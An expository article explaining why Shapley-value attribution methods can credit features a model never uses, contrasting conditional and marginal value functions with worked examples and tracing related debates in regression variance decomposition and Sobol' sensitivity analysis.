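# The redundant-feature paradox: why attribution methods credit features a model does not use

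## What is the redundant-feature paradox?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each input variable, or feature, a number for its part in that prediction. Several popular methods compute this number with the Shapley value, a rule Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. The redundant-feature paradox is that these methods can credit a feature the model does not use when that feature carries much the same information as one the model does use.

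Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give an example from American health-survey data. Their model uses waist circumference, age, income and blood pressure to predict whether a person will die within five years. It does not use body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by the square of height. They computed Shapley values in two standard ways. One gave BMI a score of zero, and the other gave it a substantial score because BMI is correlated with features that the model does use.

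The redundant-feature paradox is that an attribution method can credit a feature for a model's output even though the feature never changes that output and the method's axioms seem to guarantee it zero credit. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) called this a paradox in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*.

### Attributions and the Shapley value

A model is a function f that takes the values x_1, ..., x_n of n features and returns a number, such as a probability or a price. A function can ignore one of its arguments, so the mortality model is a function of five features even though it ignores BMI. Capital letters stand for features as random variables, and small letters stand for their values in the case being explained. An attribution gives each feature a signed number, and these numbers add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the difference between the prediction for this case and the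 average prediction.

For a linear model with independent features, the split is easy to find. If feature i has value x_i, average μ_i and coefficient β_i, its attribution is the coefficient times the difference from the average, β_i(x_i − μ_i). A large set of decision trees or a neural network has no such coefficients. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason researchers turned to game theory.

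Game theorists describe a joint effort by a function v that assigns a payoff v(S) to every coalition S, which is a group of players. Chen and colleagues use the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose it has two employees, Ann and Ben. If neither comes to work, the company makes no profit. Ann alone earns it 40, Ben alone 20, and the two together 100. If Ann arrives first, she adds 40 and Ben adds the remaining 60. If Ben arrives first, he adds 20 and Ann adds 80. The Shapley value averages each employee's contribution over the two orders of arrival, which gives Ann (40 + 80)/2 = 60 and Ben (60 + 20)/2 = 40.

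With n players there are n! orders. Player i's contribution depends only on who came before, not on the order in which they came, so the average simplifies to a sum over coalitions:

φ_i = sum over all S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

|S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three players, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S containing one other player, and 1/3 when S contains both others.

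The formula owes its standing to a uniqueness theorem. With v scaled so that the empty coalition earns nothing, it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms for all games:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the payoff of the full coalition.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them receive the same value.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
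- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's value in it is the sum of that player's values in the two.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines the proof. In a game that pays a fixed amount c when a group T is complete and nothing otherwise, the null-player axiom gives players outside T zero, while symmetry and efficiency give each member of T an equal share of c. Every game is a sum of such games, so additivity determines the values in all other games. Shapley needed only three axioms because his efficiency axiom applied to any group that by itself determines all payoffs, which already forces a null player's value to zero (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*). The list of four follows the naming in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989), which also proves that for any one game it is enough to impose the axioms on games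 built from its subgames.

### From a model to a game

A company can observe its profit on a day when Ben stays at home, but a model f can't be run without a feature, because it needs a value for every argument. Computing Shapley values for a prediction therefore requires first constructing a game from f, with the features as players. When all features are present, the payoff must be the prediction f(x). *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) points out that the axioms leave open what the payoff should be when some features are absent, so whoever constructs the game has to choose it.

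One option is to train a separate model for each of the 2^n subsets of features. This takes a lot of computation, and the resulting attributions describe those models rather than the original. Another option is to replace each absent feature with a fixed baseline value such as zero. The result then depends on what zero represents in the data. In an example by Chen and colleagues, a man's sex contributes 0 to a prediction if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, although the two models are equivalent.

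The most common solution is to average the prediction over many plausible values of the absent features. Practitioners usually draw those values by one of two rules, and the paradox depends on the difference between them. In both rules, S is the set of features whose values are treated as known, and "rest" is the set of all other features.

The conditional value function draws the absent features from their distribution given the known ones:

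v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

If the known feature is a waist of 110 cm, the average is taken over the ages, incomes and blood pressures of people with that waist size.

The marginal value function fixes the known features and draws the absent ones from the whole population, whatever the known values are:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Now the average pairs a waist of 110 cm with the ages, incomes and blood pressures of everyone in the data, which breaks the link between known and absent features. Each set of absent values still comes from one person, so the links among the absent features remain.

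Both rules return the average prediction E[f(X)] for the empty coalition and f(x) for the full coalition, so the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)] under either rule.

A hiring model from Merrick and Taly illustrates the two rules. It recommends an applicant to a moving company, with a score of 1, only if the applicant is male and lifts well. Of all applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women, none of whom lift well. The applicant being considered is a man who lifts well.

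| Known features | Conditional v(S) | Marginal v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Male | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Good lifter | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Once the applicant's lifting ability is known, the conditional rule uses only good lifters, all of whom are men, and gives 1.00. The marginal rule draws a sex from the full pool, which is 90% male, and gives 0.90. Averaging over the two orders splits a total of 0.5 into 0.028 for sex and 0.472 for lifting under the conditional rule, and into 0.05 and 0.45 under the marginal rule.

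The symmetry axiom does not guarantee equal credit for inputs that a model treats identically. In this example, the model treats lifting and sex identically and the applicant has the value 1 in both, yet both rules give lifting far more credit. The axiom still holds because it applies to the game v, where the two features are not interchangeable. Knowing that someone lifts well raises the expected score more than knowing that he is male.

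The null-player axiom likewise guarantees zero credit only to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition in v. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) states a stronger axiom about f itself, that a feature should get zero credit if changing its value, with all other inputs held fixed, never changes the model's output. The paper calls this axiom "Dummy", but "dummy axiom for models" is a safer name because game theorists also use "dummy" for the null player. The paradox is possible because a feature can be unused in f without being a null player in v.

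### When the two value functions agree

If the features are independent, the distribution of the absent features given the known ones is the same as their distribution in the whole population, so the two value functions are equal for every coalition and produce the same attributions. In a 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues checked this on the model f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3 at the point (1, 1, 1), with three independent features of mean zero. Both rules gave attributions of 1, 2 and 3. When they made the features correlated, the conditional rule divided the credit differently.

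The two value functions agree when the features are independent, but they can also agree when the features are dependent. Sarpong and Commey's claim that they agree only under independence is therefore too strong. For example, let X_1 be normally distributed with mean zero, and let a fair coin flip decide whether X_2 equals X_1 or −X_1. The features are dependent, but knowing the value of one doesn't change the mean of the other. For the model f(x) = x_1 + x_2, the value functions depend only on these means, so they are equal.

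The independence assumption also explains why both versions share a name. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the framework behind the best-known software for Shapley attributions. The paper defined SHAP values using the conditional expectation, which is hard to compute, and approximated it with the marginal expectation by assuming that features are independent. Real features seldom are, so the definition and the approximation can give different answers.

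### Rival names

Researchers have not settled on one set of terms. In 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* distinguished "observational" from "interventional" expectations, while *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* used "conditional" and "marginal" for the same two.

| Conditional value function | Marginal value function | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
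| Observational | Interventional | Chen and colleagues (2020) |
| Conditional | Marginal | Chen and colleagues (2022) |
| Conditional Expectations Shapley (CES) | Random Baseline Shapley (RBShap) | Sundararajan and Najmi |
| On-manifold | Off-manifold | Chen and colleagues (2022) |

The "manifold" in the last row is the set of feature combinations that can occur in the data. Game theorists call v(S with i) − v(S) a "marginal contribution", but this term is unrelated to the marginal value function. Using just "contribution" avoids the confusion.

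"Interventional" is the easier word to misunderstand. In the study of causes, an intervention sets a variable to a value by outside action, written do(X = x). Janzing and colleagues apply the idea to the model's inputs, which they distinguish from the person's true features. Entering a smaller waist measurement into the mortality model changes neither the person's actual waist nor the recorded blood pressure. The computation can therefore be done without knowing what causes what in the real world. Even in this sense, usage is loose. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) also counts as interventional a method that draws every absent feature separately, which destroys the links among the absent features too.

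### Three questions about a feature

Much of the dispute arises because "this feature matters" can answer three different questions. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) formalizes each question by defining what it would mean for the feature not to matter.

A feature is irrelevant in the functional sense if some function g of the other features alone reproduces f for every possible input. This doesn't depend on the data, so BMI is irrelevant to the mortality model no matter how closely it tracks waist circumference.

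Whether a feature carries information about the output depends on the data and on what else is known. Taken alone, BMI carries information about the mortality model's output, because people with a high BMI tend to have large waists. Once the four features that the model reads are known, BMI adds no information, because those four determine the output. A feature can also become informative only once another is known. If an outcome is 1 exactly when two fair coins land differently, neither coin alone is informative, but together they determine the outcome. Researchers disagree about whether a feature like BMI should count, a dispute that Kumar and colleagues call the "indirect influence" debate.

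Raskutti and colleagues prove that the functional test and the test for information beyond all other features give the same answer when the outcome is a sufficiently smooth, noiseless function of the features and the other features do not determine the feature in question. A redundant feature violates the last condition. Let X_2 be a perfect copy of X_1 and let f(x) = x_1. Anyone who knows X_2 learns nothing more from X_1, so X_1 fails the information test even though the model uses it.

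Whether changing a feature in the world would change the output depends on causal relationships. A person who loses weight lowers their BMI and usually their waist measurement too, so the prediction of a model that uses waist measurement but not BMI changes. The answer also depends on whether "output" means the model's prediction or the real outcome. Turning the needle of a barometer changes the forecast of a model that uses the barometer reading, but it doesn't change the weather. For the real outcome, Raskutti and colleagues show that if a feature's values were assigned at random, as in an experiment, its association with the outcome is zero exactly when its causal effect is zero. Health surveys don't assign people's waist measurements. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, therefore treat the effect of altering a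 model's input as an association, and look for the further conditions under which it reveals a direct cause of the outcome.

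## How does a feature the model never reads come to receive credit?

Under the conditional value function, an unused feature can receive credit because its value gives information about the features the model does use. Conditioning on that value changes the model's expected output, and this change is included in the unused feature's Shapley value. Janzing and colleagues show this with an example small enough to compute in full.

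### Two identical features

The model f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 uses the first feature and ignores the second. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the two are always equal. Half of all cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The average prediction is 1/2. For the case (1, 1) the prediction is 1, so the attributions must add up to the difference, 1/2.

| Known features | Conditional v(S) | Marginal v(S) |
|---|---|---|
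| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x_1 | 1 | 1 |
| x_2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only where x_2 alone is known. If x_2 = 1, then x_1 = 1 too, so the conditional rule gives an expected output of 1. The marginal rule holds x_2 at 1 but draws x_1 from the whole population, where it equals 1 half the time.

Under the conditional rule, whichever feature joins first raises v from 1/2 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives both features the same attribution:

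φ_1 = φ_2 = ½ × [(1 − ½) + (1 − 1)] = ¼

Under the marginal rule, x_1 adds 1/2 in either order and x_2 adds nothing, so the attributions are 1/2 and 0. For the case (0, 0), the prediction lies below the average, so the signs flip. The attributions are then −1/4 each under the conditional rule, and −1/2 and 0 under the marginal rule.

The unused feature gets all its credit from the order in which it joins first. In any model, once a coalition contains every feature the model uses, it determines the output, and adding an unused feature changes nothing under either rule. An unused feature's credit can therefore come only from coalitions that lack at least one used feature. A method that compared only the full set of features with the full set minus one would give it zero, but the Shapley value averages over coalitions of all sizes. *MinShap* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a feature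 can have a positive Shapley value even though it is redundant once all the other features are known.

Raskutti and colleagues find the same pattern when v measures prediction error instead of a single prediction. In their example, X_1 influences X_2, X_2 influences X_3, and X_3 influences the outcome, with some noise at each step. X_1 adds no predictive information once X_3 is known, but it still receives credit because it improves predictions in the coalitions that lack X_3.

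x_2 receives credit even when it is an imperfect copy of x_1. Suppose the two binary features agree in 90% of cases, while each still equals 1 half of the time. Knowing that x_2 = 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, and learning that x_1 = 1 raises it by a further 0.1. For the case (1, 1), the conditional attributions are 0.3 for x_1 and 0.2 for x_2. If the features agree only half of the time, they are independent, and x_2 gets zero.

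### More copies, less credit

Suppose k features are identical and the model uses only one of them. Under the conditional rule, every non-empty coalition has the same value because any copy determines all the others. The first feature to join therefore gets all the credit. Each copy is equally likely to join first, so each receives 1/k of the total. With ten copies of the binary feature, all equal to 1, the used feature gets 0.05 and the nine unused copies get 0.45 between them. Adding more copies brings the used feature's attribution arbitrarily close to zero, even though the model has not changed.

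As copies are added, the marginal attributions stay at 1/2 for the used feature and zero for every copy. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) notes that removing null players from a game does not change the other players' Shapley values. Unused features are null players in the marginal game, so adding them does not dilute the used feature's credit.

The same arithmetic appears in data markets, where the players are sellers who can make money by copying their data. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives an example in which two sellers offer identical data and each receive half of the payment. If one of them offers her data a second time, the market has three identical players, and she collects two thirds although the buyer's predictions are no better. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that a seller's total rises with the number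 of her copies in games where a player's contribution shrinks as the coalition grows and a copy adds nothing when its original is present. In *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026), the players are whole models. Two models with identical outputs get 1/2 each, and the paper concludes from this that the Shapley value cannot detect redundancy.

If the model also uses other features, a copy changes their attributions as well. Kumar and colleagues work this out for features A and B and a perfect copy C of B. Write a_0 for A's contribution when it joins first and a_1 for its contribution when B is already present, and define b_0 and b_1 for B in the same way. Without C, the attributions are

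φ_A = a_0/2 + a_1/2
φ_B = b_0/2 + b_1/2

With C as a third player, they become

φ_A = a_0/3 + 2a_1/3
φ_B = φ_C = b_0/3 + b_1/6

The weights change because A now joins first in only a third of the orders, while B or C joins before it in the other two thirds. B and C together receive 2b_0/3 + b_1/3. This total is more than B's old attribution if B contributes more alone than after A, and less if B contributes less alone.

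Take A and B to be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let the model ignore C. For the case where all three equal 1, the conditional attributions are:

| Model output | A and B without C | A with C | B and C, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 0.500 each | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 if both are 1, otherwise 0 | 0.375 each | 0.417 | 0.167 |
| 1 if either is 1, otherwise 0 | 0.125 each | 0.083 | 0.083 |

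In the sum, the copy takes half of B's attribution and A's stays the same. In the second model, where each coin matters more once the other is known to be 1, B and C together get 0.333, less than the 0.375 that B had alone, and A gains. In the third model, where either coin suffices, B and C together get 0.167 instead of 0.125, and A loses. Adding the copy changes A's attribution in the second and third models even though A and the copy are uncorrelated.

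Other value functions divide credit among copies in a similar way. *What makes you unique?* (2021) uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to score the variables in a dataset by how much they help single out one record. When a variable is copied, the original and the copy get equal scores, which are lower than the original's earlier score unless the variable is constant. A variable also keeps a score above zero when some combination of the others determines it exactly.

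### Sparse data turns every feature into a copy

Computing the conditional value function directly from a table of data can give unused features credit even without any real correlation. This method averages the model's predictions over all rows that match the case on the known features. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a case whose feature values each appear in no other row. If any feature is known, only the case's own row matches, so v(S) equals f(x) for every non-empty coalition S. This is the same game as the one with k identical features, so all features get the same attribution.

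Their example has two features, x and y, and a model that outputs y². Nearly all rows are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and a very rare row is (5, 5). The average prediction is close to 2.5, and the prediction for the rare row is 25. Each feature gets half of the 22.5 difference, although the model ignores x. If x is left out of the features to be explained, y gets all 22.5.

Sundararajan and Najmi also tried the method on data from 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only BMI, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement, but the other seven features also received non-zero conditional attributions. When the researchers added a tiny amount of noise, which makes the values unique, all ten features received identical attributions. They then counted rows as matching if the values lay within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other, and the attributions changed with the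 threshold. The credit for the seven unused features therefore mixes real correlation with the effect of having few matching rows, and this experiment does not separate the two.

### Correlated normal features

A formula for continuous features avoids the problem of matching rows. Let X_1 and X_2 be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, and keep the model f(x_1, x_2) = x_1. Among cases in which X_2 has the value x_2, the mean of X_1 is r·x_2. The conditional value function is therefore

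v(none) = 0
v(x_1 known) = x_1
v(x_2 known) = r·x_2
v(both known) = x_1

If feature 1 joins first, it adds x_1 and feature 2 adds nothing. If feature 2 joins first, it adds r·x_2 and feature 1 adds the remaining x_1 − r·x_2. The averages are

φ_1 = x_1 − r·x_2/2
φ_2 = r·x_2/2

The two attributions must add up to x_1 because the average prediction is zero. With r = 0, the unused feature gets nothing. With r = 1, the two features always have equal values and each gets half of the prediction, as in the binary example. The marginal attributions are x_1 for the used feature and 0 for the unused one at every r. In *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016), Owen and Prieur divided the variance of the output instead of a single prediction. The unused feature received r²/2 and the used one 1 − r²/2.

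Suppose that X_1 is waist circumference and X_2 is BMI, both measured in standard deviations from the average, with r = 0.8. The model uses only the waist. A person has an average waist, x_1 = 0, and a BMI two standard deviations above the average, x_2 = 2. The prediction is 0, exactly the average, yet the conditional attributions are −0.8 for the waist and +0.8 for BMI. The two orders show where these numbers come from:

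| Order | Contribution of BMI | Contribution of waist |
|---|---|---|
| BMI first | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| Waist first | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +0.8 | −0.8 |

People with a BMI this high have waists 1.6 standard deviations above the average, so learning the BMI raises the expected prediction by 1.6. Learning that the waist is average then lowers it by 1.6. If we learn the waist first, neither measurement changes the expected prediction.

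BMI gets a positive score because a high BMI usually goes with a high prediction. The waist gets a negative score because it is small for someone with this BMI. Among people with the same BMI, the waist has a standard deviation of 0.6, and this person's waist is about 2.7 standard deviations below the group's mean. Neither score describes how the model responds to its inputs. The model gives everyone with an average waist an average prediction, whatever their BMI, so the −0.8 does not mean that an average waist lowers the output. The marginal attributions for this person are both zero.

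Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the formula for a linear model that may use both features, f(x) = β_0 + β_1·x_1 + β_2·x_2:

φ_1 = β_1·x_1 + (r/2)(β_2·x_1 − β_1·x_2)
φ_2 = β_2·x_2 + (r/2)(β_1·x_2 − β_2·x_1)

Rozenfeld finds the second terms hard to interpret. Since they are equal in size and opposite in sign, we can read them as a transfer in which each feature starts with its marginal attribution and the correlation moves some credit from one to the other. With β_1 = 1 and β_2 = 0, the transfer from feature 1 to feature 2 is r·x_2/2, which is the unused feature's whole attribution. The transfer is zero when β_2·x_1 = β_1·x_2, so the two rules can agree on a particular case even though the features are correlated.

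Rozenfeld specifies only the features' means, variances and correlation, but deriving the formula also requires the mean of each feature, given the other, to be a linear function of that other feature's value. This holds for normal distributions but not for many others.

With more than two normal features, the conditional attributions of a linear model remain linear in the feature values. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) writes them as

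φ_j = βᵀ D_j (x − μ)

Here β is the list of coefficients, μ is the list of averages, and D_j is a matrix that depends only on the variances and correlations. For two features with unit variance, the matrix for feature 2 has the rows (0, r/2) and (−r/2, 1). Setting a feature's own coefficient to zero removes only one row of its matrix from the calculation, so the other coefficients can still contribute to its credit through the remaining rows.

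If the features are independent, every entry of D_j is zero except the one that links feature j to itself. The attribution then reduces to β_j(x_j − μ_j), as Aas, Jullum and Løland prove in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019). A feature with a zero coefficient therefore gets a zero score. The marginal rule gives the same expression whether or not the features are correlated. In a linear model with three correlated variables, *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* finds that each marginal attribution is the variable's coefficient times its value.

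### Why this does not violate the axioms

The null-player axiom requires zero attribution only for a feature that adds nothing to any coalition in v. In the binary example under the conditional rule, adding x_2 to the empty coalition raises v from 1/2 to 1, so the axiom does not rule out an attribution of 1/4.

Janzing and colleagues make the same point by treating v as a function of two switches, z_1 and z_2, which are 1 if the corresponding feature is known and 0 if it is not. For the case (1, 1), the conditional game is

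v = 1/2 if both switches are 0, and 1 otherwise

This function plainly depends on z_2, although f does not depend on x_2. The marginal game is

v = 1/2 + z_1/2

Here the second switch has no effect. The Shapley value divides v correctly in both games. The games differ in whether v, like f, is unaffected by x_2.

The dummy axiom for models requires zero attribution for every feature the model does not use. Shapley's theorem does not imply this axiom, because the theorem involves neither f nor the distribution of the data. The marginal rule does satisfy it. Adding an unused feature i to a coalition S replaces random draws of X_i with the fixed value x_i. The model ignores that input, and the other absent features keep the same distribution, so the average prediction does not change. Hence v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, and by the null-player axiom the attribution is zero.

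Under the conditional rule, adding feature i also changes the distribution from which the other absent features are drawn. If some of those features affect f, the average can change even though the model ignores x_i. The theorem cannot determine whether one should insist on the demand for f.

### When an unused feature scores zero after all

An unused feature's conditional attribution is always zero if the feature is independent of all the other features taken together. Knowing its value then does not change the expected output, whichever other features are known, so it is a null player in v as well.

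A feature the model ignores can receive credit even if it is independent of each used feature separately. Let X_1 and X_2 be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, let X_3 equal 1 exactly when they differ, and let the model be f(x) = x_1. X_3 alone carries no information about X_1, but X_2 and X_3 together determine it. For the case (1, 1, 0), adding X_3 to the coalition containing only X_2 therefore raises v from 1/2 to 1. That coalition has a weight of 1/6 in the Shapley formula, so X_3 gets 1/12. X_2, which the model also ignores, likewise gets 1/12, and X_1 gets 1/3.

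An unused feature can also receive credit when it has zero correlation with the feature the model uses. Let X_1 be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let X_2 be its square. Their correlation is zero because large positive and large negative values of X_1 both go with large values of X_2. If the model is f(x) = x_2, it doesn't use X_1, but X_1 still determines the output. At x_1 = 2 the prediction is 4 and the average output is 1, so each feature gets half of the difference, 1.5.

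The same pair shows that an unused feature can score zero even when it depends on the feature the model uses. If the model is f(x) = x_1, X_2 is the unused feature. Knowing that X_2 is 4 leaves X_1 equally likely to be 2 or −2, so the expected output stays at zero. X_2 therefore adds nothing to any coalition and gets zero in every case. An attribution based on expected outputs reflects only dependencies that change the expected output.

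An unused feature can also score zero by coincidence on a single input. The formula r·x_2/2 gives zero whenever x_2 equals its average. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) therefore go too far in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* when they state that, for f(X_1, X_2) = X_1 with dependent features, the unused feature's conditional attribution is non-zero at every point.

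A zero score is equally poor evidence that the model ignores a feature. Raskutti and colleagues point out that the null-player axiom gives zero to a feature that never contributes, but a feature that does contribute can also score zero, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. In the earlier example of normal features with r = 0.8, suppose a person has a BMI of x_2 = 2 and a waist of x_1 = 0.8. The waist adds 0.8 if it joins first and 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8 if it joins second, so its conditional attribution is zero. BMI receives the entire prediction of 0.8, although the model uses only the waist.

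## How have statisticians scored correlated predictors?

Statisticians argued about how to credit redundant features decades before anyone used Shapley values to explain machine-learning models. The problem arose in linear regression, where researchers want to know how much each of several correlated features matters for an outcome. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, reviews this work and cites a 1968 overview by Darlington that compared several measures. These measures all give the same result when the features are uncorrelated, but their results can be very different when the features are correlated.

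### Dividing the explained variance

A linear regression writes the outcome as Y = β_0 + β_1X_1 + ... + β_nX_n + error, where the error is uncorrelated with the features. R² is the fraction of the variance of Y that the features explain, and researchers often want to divide it into one share per feature. For two features with variance 1 and correlation r, the explained variance is

β_1² + β_2² + 2rβ_1β_2

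If r = 0, the third term is zero and each feature's share is its squared coefficient. Otherwise, the third term depends on both features, and the statistician has to choose how to divide it between them.

Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, picture the explained variance as two overlapping circles. The part that only feature 1 explains is a, the part that only feature 2 explains is c, and the overlap is b. One possible score is a feature's R² on its own, which equals its squared correlation with the outcome. The two features then score a + b and b + c, so the overlap counts twice. Another is the feature's "usefulness", the increase in R² when it is added to a regression that already contains all the others. The features then score a and c, and neither gets the overlap. Two highly correlated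 features can both have low usefulness even if together they explain most of the variance in the outcome.

In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed a compromise, now known as LMG after their initials. LMG adds the features to the regression one at a time, records how much R² rises at each step, and averages each feature's increases over all orders of entry. With two features, the scores are a + b/2 and c + b/2. LMG scores are the Shapley values of a game in which the payoff of a set of features is the R² of a regression on that set, although Lindeman, Merenda and Gold did not derive them that way. Others reinvented the method several times. Chevan and Sutherland generalized it in 1991 as "hierarchical partitioning", Stufken pointed out in 1992 that their proposal was a Shapley value, and Lipovetsky and Conklin arrived at it from game theory in 2001.

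The overlap b can be negative, which a picture of overlapping circles can't show. Suppose both coefficients are 1 and r = −0.5. Together the features explain a variance of 1, but each alone explains only 0.25, because the other tends to move the outcome the opposite way. Each adds 0.75 when it enters second, so the overlap is −0.5. LMG gives each feature 0.5.

For two features with variance 1, the calculation is short. If feature 1 enters first, it explains (β_1 + rβ_2)². If it enters second, it adds β_1²(1 − r²). The average of the two is

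LMG_1 = β_1² + rβ_1β_2 + (r²/2)(β_2² − β_1²)

Each feature gets half of the mixed term. The last term moves variance from the feature with the larger squared coefficient to the other. If β_1 = 0, feature 1 still receives r²β_2²/2. With β_2 = 1, this is the r²/2 that Owen and Prieur later found for an unused feature.

### Must a zero coefficient mean zero importance?

Grömping lists four criteria that statisticians have proposed for a division of R²:

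- Proper decomposition: the shares add up to the explained variance.
- Non-negativity: no share is negative.
- Exclusion: a feature with a coefficient of zero gets a share of zero.
- Inclusion: a feature with a non-zero coefficient gets a non-zero share.

Exclusion is the regression version of the dummy axiom for models. LMG meets the other three criteria but fails exclusion whenever a feature with a zero coefficient helps explain the outcome in some smaller regression.

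An older method satisfies exclusion but not non-negativity. In 1960 Hoffman proposed multiplying each feature's standardized coefficient by the feature's correlation with the outcome. These products add up to R², and a feature with a zero coefficient gets a score of zero. But a score can also be negative. If the coefficients are 1 and −0.5 and the features have a correlation of r = 0.8, the explained variance is 0.45, and Hoffman's method assigns 0.60 to feature 1 and −0.15 to feature 2. Grömping rejects the method because a share of variance should not be negative.

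Feldman treated all four criteria as strict requirements and in 2005 proposed a method that meets them, the proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD). It averages the same increases in R² as LMG but gives the orders of entry unequal weights. An order gets a large weight if its first features leave little of the explainable variance for the later ones. With two features of variance 1, the weight of the order in which feature 1 enters first is

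β_1² / (β_1² + β_2²)

As β_2 shrinks to zero, this weight rises to 1. Feature 2 then always enters last, where it adds nothing, so its share is zero. With more features, all the weight goes to orders in which the features with zero coefficients come last.

LMG and PMVD can also disagree about features whose coefficients are small but nonzero. With coefficients of 1 and 0.1 and r = 0.8, LMG gives feature 2 about 35% of the explained variance, and PMVD gives it about 1%. PMVD weights the orders in which features enter the model unequally even when the features are uncorrelated. In one of Grömping's examples, three uncorrelated features have coefficients 4, 1 and 0.3. PMVD gives the order from largest to smallest a weight of 0.86, whereas LMG gives each of the six orders 1/6. Both methods still assign the same shares in that example, because an uncorrelated feature adds the same amount of explained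 variance in every order.

Grömping's R package relaimpo computes LMG and PMVD. BHT Berlin offers a version with PMVD for users outside the United States.

Grömping thinks that whether exclusion is desirable depends on why someone asks about importance. Feldman considered a feature with a zero coefficient "spurious". This is reasonable for prediction, because such a feature adds nothing once all the features with non-zero coefficients are available.

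The case against exclusion comes from causal questions, such as where to intervene. Suppose that X_1 affects the outcome only by influencing X_2 and X_3. Exercise, for instance, might lower blood pressure only by changing weight and fitness. The regression coefficient of X_1 is zero because X_2 and X_3 already carry its whole effect. Yet X_1 does influence the outcome, and Grömping sees no reason to give it a share of zero. If X_1 is instead only a by-product of X_2, its coefficient is again zero, but a share of zero seems right. The same regression model fits both situations, so we cannot tell from the regression alone which one holds. Grömping concludes that exclusion is not a reasonable requirement when the question is causal. She reads LMG's transfer of variance between correlated features as a precaution for when the causal structure is unknown.

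Her argument shows that exclusion can give the wrong answer to a causal question, but not that LMG gives the right one. Suppose the outcome equals X_2, and X_1 has correlation r with it, both with variance 1. If X_1 causes X_2 and nothing else links them, raising X_1 by one unit raises the outcome by r on average. If X_2 causes X_1, raising X_1 does not change the outcome. LMG gives X_1 a share of r²/2 in both cases, so the share does not measure X_1's causal effect in either.

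### Sobol' indices and Shapley effects

Engineers face a similar question when they simulate floods, epidemics or the mechanics of a structure with numerical models. The inputs are uncertain, and engineers use sensitivity analysis to measure how much each one contributes to the variance of the output. The output Y is a function of the inputs, Y = f(X), with no error term, so they are studying the model itself, as in the redundant-feature paradox.

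The standard tools are the Sobol' indices. The first-order index of X_i is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

To compute it, one finds the average output for each value of X_i and measures how much these averages vary. It is the fraction of the output's variance that knowledge of X_i alone removes on average. The total index is

T_i = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X_i)] / Var(Y)

T_i is the fraction of the variance that remains, on average, when every other input is known. If the inputs are independent, T_i − S_i is the fraction that comes from interactions between X_i and other inputs.

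The Shapley effect of X_i is its Shapley value in the game v(S) = Var(E[Y | X_S]) / Var(Y). S_i is the contribution of X_i when it is added first, and T_i is its contribution when it is added last. With two inputs, these are the only positions, so the Shapley effect is the average of S_i and T_i.

Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, apply all three to the model Y = X_1, where X_1 and X_2 are normal with variance 1 and correlation r. X_1 alone determines the output, so S_1 = 1. Once X_2 is known, a fraction 1 − r² of the variance remains, so T_1 = 1 − r². X_2 alone explains a fraction r² of the variance and adds nothing once X_1 is known, so S_2 = r² and T_2 = 0. The Shapley effects are therefore 1 − r²/2 for X_1 and r²/2 for X_2.

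| Index | Input | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | X_1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First-order | X_2 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Total | X_1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Total | X_2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | X_1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Shapley effect | X_2 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

Only the Shapley effects add up to 1 at every r. At r = 1, the first-order indices add up to 2 because each input alone explains all the variance. The total indices add up to 0 because neither input is needed once the other is known.

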